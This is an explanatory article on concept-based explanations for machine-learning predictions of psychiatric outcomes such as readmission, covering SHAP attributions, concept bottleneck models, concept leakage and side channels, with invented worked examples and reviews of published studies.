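# Concept-based explanations for predictions of psychiatric outcomes

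## Psychiatric predictions and explanations in terms of concepts

A concept-based explanation accounts for a model's prediction in terms a specialist would use, and gives each term a number showing how much it raised or lowered the result. In psychiatry, the concepts are clinically meaningful properties of a patient or a record, such as anxiety, insomnia or a previous suicide attempt. The predicted outcome is a psychiatric event or state, such as readmission to hospital, suicidal behaviour, the onset of psychosis or response to a drug. Researchers mostly intend these explanations for clinical decision support, which is software that informs or advises a clinician about one patient but leaves the decision to the clinician.

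Much of the work uses clinicians' notes. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (2026), a review of 101 studies, covers one team that predicted mental health crises among 59,750 patients of the British National Health Service and another that predicted suicide after discharge among 448,788 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Other models use coded fields from hospital databases. *Individualized prediction of psychiatric readmissions for patients with major depressive disorder* lists age, marital status, source of payment, length of stay and number of earlier admissions among its inputs. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, used transcripts of interviews that clinicians conduct to identify people at high risk of psychosis. Wang, Azimi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration*,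 used data from phones and wearable sensors.

Clinical notes matter more in psychiatry than in most of medicine. A cardiologist can order a blood test for heart damage, but a psychiatrist has to ask how badly a patient sleeps and record the answer in a note. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) point out in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* that reliable biological markers of psychiatric disorders remain hard to find despite long effort. Clinicians also use standard rating scales inconsistently and infrequently, according to the review of 101 studies, so the record often contains no score for a symptom that staff knew about. Recorded diagnoses can also be unreliable. In *Predicting One-Year Psychiatric Rehospitalization Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods*, Aydın, Karaca and colleagues (2026) left diagnostic codes out of their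 model because they did not trust the codes that clinicians enter during emergency and first admissions.

Symptoms can be hard to extract correctly from free text. For example, "Patient denies memory loss" names a symptom but reports its absence. One tool in the review, TextHunter, extracts more than 40 mental health symptoms from notes with a median precision of 90%, so about one in ten flagged mentions of a typical symptom is wrong. In *Analysis of Risk Factor Domains in Psychosis Patient Health Records*, Holderness, Miller and colleagues (2018) argue that a readmission model has to begin by extracting interpretable topics, because psychiatric notes vary in topic and vocabulary. *Assessing the Efficacy of Clinical Sentiment Analysis and Topic Extraction* (2019) applied this approach to 2,346 notes from 183 patients with psychosis, and reduced each admission to 45 features that a clinician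 could read.

### One patient, three explanations

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman is about to be discharged from an inpatient unit after 16 days. At her hospital, 23% of patients come back within six months. Three versions of the software, one using words, one using data fields and one using concepts, all estimate her risk at 41%. Each column below divides the 18-percentage-point difference among the inputs. Each input's share is called its attribution.

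| Words in her notes | Data fields | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| "sleep" +4 | two admissions in the past year +9 | previous admission +8 |
| "pacing" +3 | stay of 16 days +3 | insomnia +6 |
| "mother" +3 | public insurance +2 | anxiety +5 |
| "denies" +2 | age 34: −1 | family support −3 |
| all other words +6 | all other fields +5 | all other concepts +2 |

The clinician can use the list of words to confirm little more than that each word occurs in the notes. "Sleep" may come from "sleep poor" or "sleep much improved". "Mother" may refer to a parent who visits every day, a parent the patient fears, or the patient herself.

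The fields, such as whether she had two admissions last year, are easy to verify. The clinician can also object to a field on principle, for example by asking why the type of insurance should count. But the fields contain almost nothing about her present condition, so the clinician cannot use their knowledge of it to assess the explanation.

The clinician can apply that knowledge to the concepts. She can ask the patient how she slept this week. If the insomnia was recorded in the admission note and the patient has slept well since a change of medication ten days ago, part of the 41% rests on old information. Using concepts also adds a step that can go wrong, because a model has to estimate the concept score, the number it assigns to the presence or strength of insomnia in the patient's data. Checking whether a word is in the note requires no such estimate.

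A model with readable inputs can still predict poorly. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted a higher score than one who was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only the order of the scores, so a model with a good AUC can still misestimate a patient's probability of readmission. *Hard for humans, hard for machines* (Boag, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021) compared kinds of input on 5,076 admissions to a Boston psychiatric unit, with readmission for any cause within 180 days as the outcome. Basic fields such as age, insurance and physical illness gave an AUC of 0.675, single words 0.692, and 75 topics that a statistical method found in the discharge summaries 0.663. Adding the topics to the fields and words raised the AUC from 0.698 to 0.701, and also adding the number of recent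 psychiatric admissions raised it to 0.726. On these data, topics added hardly any accuracy, so the case for using them has to rest on how easy they are to read.

The Turkish hospital data of Aydın and colleagues are even more discouraging. The team identified twelve themes in 622 discharge summaries, all familiar to psychiatrists, but the best model predicted readmission with an AUC of only 0.602. Nine of the twelve themes, including suicidal ideation and psychotic symptoms, had no significant association with readmission even when examined individually. After the team adjusted for other factors, only a previous psychiatric admission predicted readmission, roughly doubling the odds. The study included only 106 readmissions at a single hospital, so it could easily have missed modest effects. Still, a chart of familiar symptom names would make this model seem more clinically insightful than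 its predictions justify.

The clinician who checks an explanation may not predict outcomes better than the model does. Boag and colleagues also asked three experienced psychiatrists and four graduate students to predict readmission from discharge summaries. On 50 summaries, the psychiatrists' balanced accuracy, the average of the share they got right among readmitted patients and the share they got right among other patients, was 0.484, which is about chance. The students reached 0.635 and the models between 0.651 and 0.770. There were only three psychiatrists, and they had never met the patients, which Boag and colleagues acknowledge put them at a disadvantage. This disadvantage suggests that clinicians might contribute more by supplying facts about the patient that are missing from the notes or recorded wrongly than by estimating overall risk.

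### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Shares like those in the table commonly come from SHAP, an attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For each input, SHAP calculates how much the prediction changes when that input is added to those already included, and averages the change over the different orders in which the inputs could be added.

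Two inputs are enough to show the arithmetic. Take a cut-down model that uses only insomnia and anxiety:

- neither present: 23%
- insomnia only: 27%
- anxiety only: 26%
- both present: 34%

If insomnia arrives first, it raises the risk from 23 to 27, or 4 points. If it arrives after anxiety, it raises the risk from 26 to 34, or 8 points. Its SHAP value is the average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(27-23)+(34-26)] = 6$$

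For anxiety, the same calculation gives $\tfrac{1}{2}[(26-23)+(34-27)] = 5$. The two values add up to 11, the difference between 23 and 34, and this additivity is a large part of the method's appeal.

The SHAP explanation also hides an interaction between the two symptoms. Insomnia alone adds 4 points and the other symptom alone adds 3. The remaining 4 points appear only when both are present, and SHAP splits them evenly. If the patient slept well, the model's figure would therefore fall by 8 points, from 34 to 26, although a clinician who sees "insomnia +6" might expect it to fall by 6. This describes only how the model's output would change, and SHAP can't show whether treating her insomnia would keep her out of hospital.

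Real models have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so the software samples combinations instead of trying them all. It also has to replace each "absent" input with something, such as a blank for a word or values from other patients for a field. The choice of replacement can change the inputs' shares of the same prediction.

### Where the concepts come from

Concept-based explanations require choosing the concepts and finding a way to score them. One option is to fix the list of concepts in advance and train a model to predict a score for each. In a concept bottleneck model, the strictest version of this approach, the predicted outcome depends only on those scores. Training such a model requires examples already labelled for each concept (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*), and expert labels are expensive.

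Wang and colleagues used a language model to label data for five predefined concepts, including sleep quantity and quality, daytime activity, and cardiac regulation and stress. For every seven-day window, they compared a participant's readings with that person's previous 28 days, then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini score from 0 to 1 how abnormal each concept looked. They ran this three times and took the median, giving less weight to scores on which the runs disagreed. They then trained a separate network to predict both the concept scores and the outcome from the raw readings. The outcomes were negative mood in young adults and depression as measured with the PHQ-9 questionnaire. The study did not predict admissions or suicide attempts, so it is only indirect evidence for those outcomes.

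Another option is to use concepts as headings and sort existing material under them. Aydın and colleagues did this with keyword lists and rules to catch negations, marking each of their twelve themes as present or absent before making any predictions. Fong and colleagues used an interview with a fixed order of questions on 15 symptom domains, so they could divide each transcript by domain and average the SHAP values within each one. Boag and colleagues used a statistical method to group words that tend to occur together, and recognised subjects such as family relationships and psychosis in the resulting groups. The weakness of all these approaches is that the material under a heading may not fit it. For example, a bar labelled "insomnia" may be longer partly because of the word "night" in "night staff".

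Researchers can also train the model first and then look for concepts in its internal activity, the numbers a network computes between input and output. If they already have a concept in mind, such as anxiety, they can record this activity for texts that mention it and texts that do not, and fit a boundary between the two sets. The direction across the boundary represents anxiety, and researchers can shift the activity along it to test whether the prediction changes. If they have no concepts in mind, they can follow the steps that *Interpreto* (2025) describes for one software library: learn recurring patterns in the activity, attach a human label to each, and estimate how much each contributes to the prediction. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, can find these patterns.

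Here, people have to add the concept labels last, often with help from another model. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) makes the same point about models that learn their concepts without labels. Lee and colleagues also warn that a classifier trained on a model's activity may detect anxiety there even though the model does not use that information in its prediction.

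### Convincing and true to the model

That warning illustrates the general distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what drove the prediction. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who hold that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. One tests faithfulness by intervening on the model, for example by removing insomnia from the input and checking whether the predicted risk falls as the explanation implies.

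In the phone-sensor model of Wang and colleagues, the concept scores accompany the prediction but don't explain it. The network computes the outcome and the concepts through separate outputs from the same internal summary of the week, so the predicted outcome doesn't depend on the concept scores. If the screen shows "sleep abnormal, 0.8" beside a prediction of low mood, changing the 0.8 to 0 would leave the prediction unchanged, even though a reader would naturally take the first as the reason for the second. The scores are still informative, since they share a source with the prediction and may well move together with it.

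Language models that answer clinical questions raise a similar problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that a correct answer can be accompanied by concepts that do not determine it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, recommends assessing plausibility and faithfulness separately. In psychiatry there is a strong temptation to skip assessing faithfulness, because almost any list that includes insomnia, anxiety and a previous admission will look sensible to a psychiatrist.

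### What clinicians are supposed to do with an explanation

The most obvious use of the explanation is to compare it with the patient. Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, want a model's inputs to correspond closely to the way clinicians already understand them. They suggest interactive displays on which a clinician switches a symptom from present to absent and watches the probability change. If the woman in the example now sleeps well, her clinician can correct the insomnia score to zero and get a new probability, provided that the outcome really depends on the score.

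A short list of concepts can also make missing information easier to notice. Suppose her partner moved out yesterday. Boag and colleagues note that undocumented social circumstances may matter a great deal to readmission, and that no model that works from notes can take them into account. A clinician who reads a list of eight concepts may notice that none of them covers the separation, which nobody would notice from the weights of 11,000 words.

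Explanations also matter for the conversation with the patient. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* ties explanation to the exchange of information needed for an informed choice, but calls all present approaches somewhat unsatisfactory. McCradden and colleagues imagine a patient who comes to an emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts. Staff send the patient away because a model rates the risk as low, based on an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. They offer the case as a warning against giving a model's output more credit than a patient's own account. It is also a fair argument for legible explanations, because if the screen showed that the old diagnosis had lowered the score, the patient and the clinician would at least have something specific to dispute.

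So far these are mostly proposals. Joyce and colleagues surveyed 15 original studies of explainable AI in mental health. Three of the eight brain-imaging studies had gone part of the way towards evaluating how people might use the explanations, and none had gone further. Studies with questionnaire data did better on this.

### The case against explaining after the fact

Some critics think it is misguided to explain a finished, opaque model by applying a second procedure to it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people expect of them in decisions about individual patients. Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object that the opaque model still makes the predictions,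 while readers get a false impression that they understand it. They call this "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*).

McCradden and colleagues apply Ghassemi and colleagues' argument to psychiatry, holding that a clinician cannot reliably tell whether an explanation is specific to this patient or reflects how the model behaves in general. That seems too strong for the two-symptom model above, where anyone can redo the sum, but it is a reasonable concern for a large network. Their other point is harder to answer. A doctor can immediately see the mistake when the explanation for a diagnosis of collapsed lung highlights the patient's shoulder. But if a high suicide risk is explained by "history of suicidality", the clinician can confirm the history but cannot objectively confirm that it contributes to the patient's present state.

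Replacing words with concepts does not answer this objection, and may make the problem worse by making the explanation more persuasive. Using the concepts to make the prediction answers part of it. Joyce and colleagues recommend keeping the opaque computation in a separate module with clinically meaningful outputs, and passing those outputs to a simple model that people can inspect. The final step then needs no after-the-fact explanation. It is still unclear how the module arrived at "insomnia, 0.8", and what clinical relevance a true but general fact about the patient has.

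The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits the criticisms and defends the field. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi supports using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The two camps still disagree about using explanations at the bedside for individual patients.

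### Three meanings of "helps"

The claim that explanations help clinicians can mean different things, the weakest being that clinicians prefer them. Fong and colleagues asked 28 clinical experts to rate the interpretability of explanation formats on a five-point scale. Word-level charts averaged 2.18, and a symptom chart with a short narrative averaged 4.32. These ratings measure plausibility and convenience, which matter because people will not use a display they cannot read. They do not establish whether the explanations would have helped any of the experts judge a patient more accurately.

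To show that an explanation helps clinicians decide better, researchers have to give them cases with and without it, including cases where the model is wrong, and count the right decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats ratings of explanations and studies of how they support decisions as separate kinds of evaluation. The two can give conflicting results, because an explanation that clinicians like may encourage over-reliance, in which they follow a wrong output although their own judgement would have been better. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, observe that an explanation may persuade while giving little evidence that the prediction is dependable. Tests with people are rare. In a count by Suh and colleagues, cited by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025)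 in *The Agony of Opacity*, fewer than 1% of papers on explainability included a human study of whether people could interpret the outputs.

The strongest claim is that patients do better when their clinicians see the concepts behind a prediction. Even if a clinician correctly concludes that the woman in the example is likely to return, she may still return because the clinic has no appointment for her until next month. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow patients after discharge and compare those whose clinicians saw the concepts with those whose clinicians saw only a figure such as 41%.

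## Models that predict through named concepts

A clinician can correct a prediction through its concepts only if the model uses those concepts to calculate the prediction. Concept bottleneck models do this by design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave this older idea its name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and showed how to build almost any neural network this way.

The model works in two steps. The first step, $g$, turns the patient's data $x$ into a short list of concept scores. The second step, $f$, turns those scores into the prediction, so that

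$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The second step, $f$, takes only $g(x)$ as input, not the original data $x$. In a readmission model, $x$ might be the notes from a hospital stay, $g(x)$ might be four scores between 0 and 1, and $f$ might be a formula short enough to work out on paper. Developers need concept labels to train the model, but not to score new patients.

Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the two steps. In independent training, developers fit the second step to the true concept labels, so it meets the first step's imperfect scores only when the model is in use. In sequential training, they fit the first step, then fit the second to the scores that the first produces. The second step can then give anxiety less weight if the first is bad at detecting it. In joint training, they fit both steps at once and minimise a weighted sum:

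$$\text{error in the outcome} + \lambda \times \text{error in the concept scores}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how far the scores can depart from the labels to improve the prediction. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the model is an ordinary network with concept names attached to its middle layer. A very large $\lambda$ amounts to sequential training.

### Correcting a readmission prediction

An invented model estimates the risk that a patient will return to hospital within six months. It adds up its evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning:

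$$L = -2.0 + 0.8\,\text{anxiety} + 1.2\,\text{insomnia} + 1.0\,\text{earlier admission} - 0.9\,\text{social support}$$

The risk is then $1/(1+e^{-L})$. One patient's scores give these results:

| | Weight | Score | Contribution | With insomnia set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Anxiety | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| Insomnia | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.96 | 0 |
| Earlier admission | 1.0 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
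| Social support | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Log-odds | | | 0.50 | −0.46 |
| Risk | | | 62% | 39% |

The insomnia score surprises the clinician because the patient has reported sleeping well. In the notes, she finds a sentence about the patient's mother, who has hardly slept for weeks. The first step mistakenly attributed the mother's insomnia to the patient. The clinician sets the score to 0, and the predicted risk falls from 62% to 39%. She doesn't need an attribution method such as SHAP, because each score's contribution to the risk is a term in the formula.

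The contributions add up as log-odds but not as percentages. For a well-supported patient with no anxiety and no earlier admission, the same insomnia score raises the risk from 5% to 13%, an increase of 8 percentage points. A screen that showed "insomnia: +23 points" would be correct for the first patient but far too high for this one.

### A corrected score is not a treated patient

The 23-point fall came from the clinician replacing a false input with 0. The patient had not changed, so the fall does not measure the benefit of curing insomnia. The software would have produced 39% from the start if the first step had read the note properly.

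Suppose another patient has the same scores and really has insomnia. The weight of 1.2 reflects how often past patients with insomnia came back, compared with patients without it whose other three scores were the same. The two groups may have differed in ways the model doesn't record. Some patients may have slept badly because they were becoming manic, and others because they lived in a noisy hostel. A sleeping tablet treats neither the mania nor the housing, so it might lower the risk by 3 points or not at all. Finding out would take a trial, or at least much stronger assumptions about cause and effect than the model contains.

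Koh and colleagues distinguish between correcting a concept's score in the model and changing the concept in the patient. Swelling often accompanies arthritis of the knee, so correcting a wrong swelling score can improve a model's estimate of severity, but making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis. In *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions*, Li, Mamouei and colleagues (2022) present a related model for heart failure and likewise accept that frequent hospital admissions predict heart failure without causing it. They still hope that clinicians will use the model to explore the effects of interventions, which is risky given that limitation.

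Some corrections are harder to classify because they depend on how the developers defined the concept. Suppose a third patient slept badly when she arrived in hospital but has slept well since her medication changed. If the developers labelled the training cases by how patients slept at discharge, her clinician should enter 0. If they labelled any insomnia during the stay, the clinician should enter 1, because a 0 would group her with patients who had no trouble sleeping during their stay. The clinician therefore needs to see the concept's definition next to its score.

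### What corrections achieved on knee x-rays

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections outside psychiatry, using 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis. The concepts were ten features that radiologists had graded, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the outcome was a severity grade from 0 to 3. Joint and sequential models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The team then replaced some of the model's concept scores with the radiologists' grades. Replacing two scores per x-ray cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

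The simulation used corrections from the dataset, not from a radiologist, and treated them as correct. A real clinician will sometimes be wrong, and may check only the scores that look too high. If she corrects false signs of risk but never adds missing ones, her corrections will lower the predicted risk on average.

The training method also affected how well corrections worked. Independent training gave the best results when the team replaced all ten scores and slightly worse results when they replaced none. Developers choosing a training method therefore have to guess how often clinicians will intervene. Corrections helped less when the second step was a simple linear formula, like the one in the readmission example, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

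Knee arthritis is unusually well suited to models that predict through named concepts. Radiologists grade it by features such as bone spurs, so the concepts come close to defining the outcome. Anxiety and insomnia do not define readmission in this way, because it also depends on whether a bed is free and whether anyone at home notices that the patient is getting worse.

Koh and colleagues also give a mathematical condition under which a bottleneck should help. They assume that the concepts are noisy linear functions of $d$ inputs and that the outcome is a noisy linear function of $k$ concepts. They compare the two models' excess error, meaning the error beyond what no model could avoid. As the number of training cases grows,

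$$\frac{\text{excess error with bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r},$$

where $r$ is the noise in the concepts divided by the noise in the outcome, both measured as variances. With four concepts and 10,000 word counts as inputs, $k/d$ is tiny. If the concepts are as noisy as the outcome, $r$ is 1 and the bottleneck model has at most about half the excess error of the other. If they have a tenth of its noise, it has at most about one eleventh. Readmission is a very noisy outcome, which favours the bottleneck. But the derivation assumes that the concepts carry everything in the inputs that bears on the outcome, and no short list of symptoms is likely to do that for readmission.

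### When a score contains more than its name

Suppose homelessness strongly predicts readmission but is not one of the four concepts. During joint training, the first step can improve the prediction by raising every homeless patient's insomnia score slightly, say from 0.6 to 0.7. This adds a small error to the insomnia score, but the better prediction outweighs it. A clinician who reads "insomnia 0.7" cannot tell that part of the score reflects homelessness. If she sets the score to 0, she also removes that information.

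This is leakage, which *SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) defines as task-relevant information in the concept layer beyond the concepts' intended meaning, and counts as damage to faithfulness. Leakage can occur even when the model predicts the concepts accurately. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.6 and 0.7 both count as "insomnia present", so the adjustment for homelessness does not affect the measured accuracy.

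Developers can test for leakage by replacing the scores with true concept values. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the predictions should improve. One of Koh and colleagues' jointly trained knee models, with $\lambda$ set to only 0.01, failed this test because its error rose slightly when they replaced its scores with the radiologists' grades.

Another test compares patients whose insomnia clinicians rated as equally severe. Among these patients, the model's insomnia scores should not predict who returns. If they do, the scores contain information that the clinicians' ratings lack, though it may be harmless, such as a finer grading of severity.

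Developers can make leakage less likely by training the first step without the outcome, as independent and sequential training do. Training then no longer rewards scores for carrying extra information about the outcome, but an insomnia score may still reflect housing if notes about homeless patients tend to resemble notes about poor sleepers. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 greatly reduces the extra information it can carry, but also erases the difference between mild and severe insomnia, which a clinician would want the model to use.

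### When the list is too short

A strict bottleneck without leakage cannot use homelessness, so two patients with the same four concept scores both get a prediction of 62%, even if one has a flat and the other sleeps in a car.

Developers can find out how much a list of concepts leaves out by training an unrestricted model on the same data and comparing it with the concept-based model. Sved and Lu made this kind of comparison between models that assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, using data from 113,918 hospital admissions. They measured performance with macro-F1, which balances missed codes against false ones and counts each of the 50 codes equally. A strict bottleneck with 160 concepts scored 0.164, while their own wider design scored 0.712.

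That gap probably overstates how much performance a strict bottleneck loses. Every code had at least one matching concept on the list, so a well-trained strict model should have done better. Sved and Lu suggest that the narrow layer weakens the signals that adjust the network during training, which is a different problem from missing concepts. A bottleneck model that matches an unrestricted one is also hard to interpret, because its list may be complete or leakage may be making up for missing concepts.

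Several lists of concepts can also work equally well. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, created an artificial dataset that seven lists could explain, and their search found six. They also tested the search on 2,252 sets of vital signs from hospital records, with a warning label they had defined from five thresholds. It recovered four of the five concepts and missed blood pressure. They propose that an expert choose among the lists, or keep one concept and have the program suggest others to complete the list.

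Choosing between lists of concepts that predict equally well would be convenient in psychiatry but risky, because a psychiatrist who picks the more familiar list gets a more plausible explanation with no evidence that it is closer to the truth. For example, one list might explain a patient's prediction by insomnia and agitation, and another by missed medication and living alone.

### Letting information past the concepts

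The simplest remedy for a short list of concepts is a side channel, which lets the second step use information that has not passed through the concepts. Li and colleagues' heart failure model supplements its named concepts with a side channel of unnamed yes/no features that the network learns from British patient records. They report accuracy comparable to that of unrestricted models.

A side channel makes correction less reliable. Koh and colleagues warn that it may carry information about a named concept, so a user cannot cleanly change that concept alone. Suppose half the influence of insomnia in the readmission example ran through unnamed features. Setting the visible score to 0 would then lower the risk to about 50% instead of 39%, and the clinician would wrongly believe she had removed the whole mistake.

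Li and colleagues add a useful check on whether a changed combination of concepts is plausible. They use their unnamed features to sort patients into groups, then look at how common the combination is within the patient's own group. If almost nobody in the group has it, they treat the hypothetical case as implausible. Similar software could warn a clinician that her correction describes a kind of patient who was rare in the model's training data.

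Other developers widen the bottleneck itself. Concept embedding models, as Sved and Lu describe them, represent each concept by many numbers instead of one. This improves prediction but leaves no single score for a clinician to inspect. To keep that score, Sved and Lu trained a separate part of their network to produce it for display. The network bases its diagnosis on a different, 768-number summary of the note and does not use the displayed scores, so a clinician who corrected a score would not change the diagnosis. Sved and Lu stress that the network builds this summary from evidence for each concept, but 768 numbers can still hold a lot of information unrelated to the concepts.

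### Psychiatric versions of the design

Three psychiatric projects come close to a concept bottleneck, but none fully builds one. Holderness and colleagues worked only on the first step, identifying concepts in notes. In a fuller 2019 account of their work on psychosis records, they chose seven areas relevant to readmission: appearance, mood, relationships, occupation, thought content, thought process and substance use. Three clinicians labelled 5,154 sentences, many of which another program might have misclassified. For example, "Prevent recurrence of psychosis" is a treatment plan and does not describe the patient's present symptoms. The team then trained networks on 2.1 million other sentences sorted by keyword. The best network reached an F1 of 0.83, against 0.66 for a method based on earlier work.

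The clinicians agreed moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.575, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about "blunted", which can describe a patient's appearance or mood. A model that learns concepts from such labels also learns their inconsistencies. More worryingly, the network missed about three in ten sentences on thought content, which includes suicidal and homicidal ideas.

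The labels also record only what a sentence is about. A note that the patient has suicidal ideas and a note that the patient has none both count as thought content. Holderness and colleagues did not predict readmission in this study. The companion paper *Assessing the Efficacy of Clinical Sentiment Analysis and Topic Extraction* added clinical sentiment, which separates good signs from bad ones within each area, and used readmission within 30 days as its outcome.

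ConceptNeuro applies named concepts to brain scans. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Neuropsychiatric Diagnosis via Concept-Guided Graph Neural Networks*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for connections between brain regions that distinguish a disorder, such as reduced connectivity between the amygdala and part of the prefrontal cortex. They removed proposals that overlapped or did not match a brain atlas, then kept the remaining connections that were strongest on average across participants. This is an odd way to find reduced connectivity, and it does not favour connections that differ between children with and without the disorder.

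The outcomes were current diagnoses and symptom counts, so ConceptNeuro is only indirect evidence about predicting later events. The team tested four kinds of network on five disorders, using scans of 7,844 children who joined the study at ages 9 to 11. Adding the concepts raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of network and disorder, by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points. With one kind of network, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.8% for anxiety and from 70.1% to 76.1% for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a second dataset of 528 young people, the task was to predict the exact number of symptoms, from 0 to 10. Adding the concepts raised accuracy by 4.9 to 12.4 points, but the highest accuracy was only 56.4%.

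The final formula for these predictions uses both the concept scores and a numerical summary of the child's whole brain. That summary is a side channel that can affect the prediction without going through the concepts. The concept scores also depend on the whole brain, because the network calculates each one by multiplying the same summary with a summary of the relevant regions. So a high score for a connection between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex does not establish that this connection is unusual in the child.

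Wang, Lei and colleagues tested whether the choice of concepts mattered by using random ones, and accuracy fell close to chance. This is evidence that the choice mattered, but it is hard to reconcile with the side channel. Ordinary networks without concepts had reached 57% to 73% on the larger dataset, so the whole-brain summary should have preserved some of that accuracy even with random concepts.

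The team also compared the model's leading concepts with those that experts in neuroimaging and psychiatry selected. For anxiety, two of the top three and seven of the top ten matched; for obsessive-compulsive disorder, one of the top three and eight of the top ten did. The experts and the language model draw on much the same published research, so they would likely agree to some extent whether or not the concepts drove the predictions. The main practical advantage of a concept like insomnia is that a psychiatrist can check it by asking the patient, which isn't possible with a brain connection.

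The phone-sensor model of Wang and colleagues, a separate team, has no bottleneck, because its five concept scores play no part in the prediction. The datasets were small, with 21 students in the study of negative mood and 28 in the study of depressive symptoms. Training with the concepts barely affected the results:

| AUC | Negative mood | Depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 0.875 | 0.813 |
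| Concept labels from a language model | 0.883 | 0.831 |
| Concept labels from a statistical detector of unusual readings | 0.830 | 0.847 |

The test for depressive symptoms used only 77 weekly questionnaires, too few to rank the methods. In both studies, the team trained the model on each student's earlier weeks and tested it on later ones. The results therefore show only how well it predicts for people it already has data on. A clinic would also need it to work for new patients.

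The concept scores can mislead. Abnormal sleep was associated with high negative mood, as a psychiatrist would expect, but the more abnormal a student's activity routine was, the lower the predicted risk tended to be. Wang and colleagues suggest that an abnormal routine may reflect more varied and engaged days. One student they present had a predicted probability of 1.000 and high abnormality scores for activity volume (0.73), sleep (0.71) and activity routine (0.71). A clinician would take all three scores as reasons for concern, although abnormal activity routine was associated with lower risk across the test data. Another concept, "context and environment", combines air pressure, the day of the week and changes of location, and it is unclear what a clinician should ask a patient whose context is abnormal.

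### Choosing concepts with clinicians

The brain-scan and phone-sensor teams relied heavily on language models, one to propose concepts and the other to label them. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and a language model develop the list of concepts together. Their system, HACHI, defines each concept as a yes/no question about a patient's notes. The language model extracts key phrases from the notes, and a statistical model finds the phrases most associated with the outcome. The language model then turns those phrases into candidate questions and answers each question for every patient. HACHI replaces a question on the list whenever a candidate improves prediction. Clinicians and data scientists then review the questions, answers and wrong predictions for an hour or two and revise the instructions for another round.

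Neither task was psychiatric. One was to predict kidney injury after general surgery, using notes from 800 patients who developed it and 800 who did not. The first list of concepts contained only patient characteristics, and the model using it had an AUC of 0.60. The clinical team noticed that the type of operation was missing. With surgical concepts added, the AUC rose to 0.70, and a third round with more precise definitions raised it to 0.73.

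On patients from a later period, the three lists scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The benefit of adding surgery therefore persisted, while the smaller gain from the third round disappeared. Psychiatric lists could easily have a similar gap. A language model prompted for patient characteristics might list many symptoms but leave out whether the patient has somewhere to live.

The other task was to identify brain injury in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head. The model using the first list of concepts reached an AUC of 0.92, which the team found suspiciously high. One of the concepts was a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn about from a scan, and many children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Feng and colleagues call this data leakage, but it differs from leakage inside a concept score because the "brain bleed" concept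 was accurately named and the leaked information came from the notes.

Another concept recorded whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness. This reflected how staff wrote their notes more than how the child was doing. The same problem can arise with psychiatric notes, since staff may write more about suicide risk when they are already worried. A concept such as "the note mentions a suicide risk assessment" could predict an attempt quite well because it reflects their concern.

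After the team removed the children who already had scan results and required questions about the patient instead of the note, the AUC was 0.90. But the new list included a normal coma score as a sign of higher risk, which made no clinical sense. The team then accepted only concepts whose direction matched the clinically expected one, according to the language model, and the AUC stayed at 0.90. ConceptNeuro uses a similar penalty. The constraint makes a model easier for clinicians to accept. However, a weight with the wrong sign may come from overlapping concepts or faulty data, and the constraint can hide that warning without fixing the problem.

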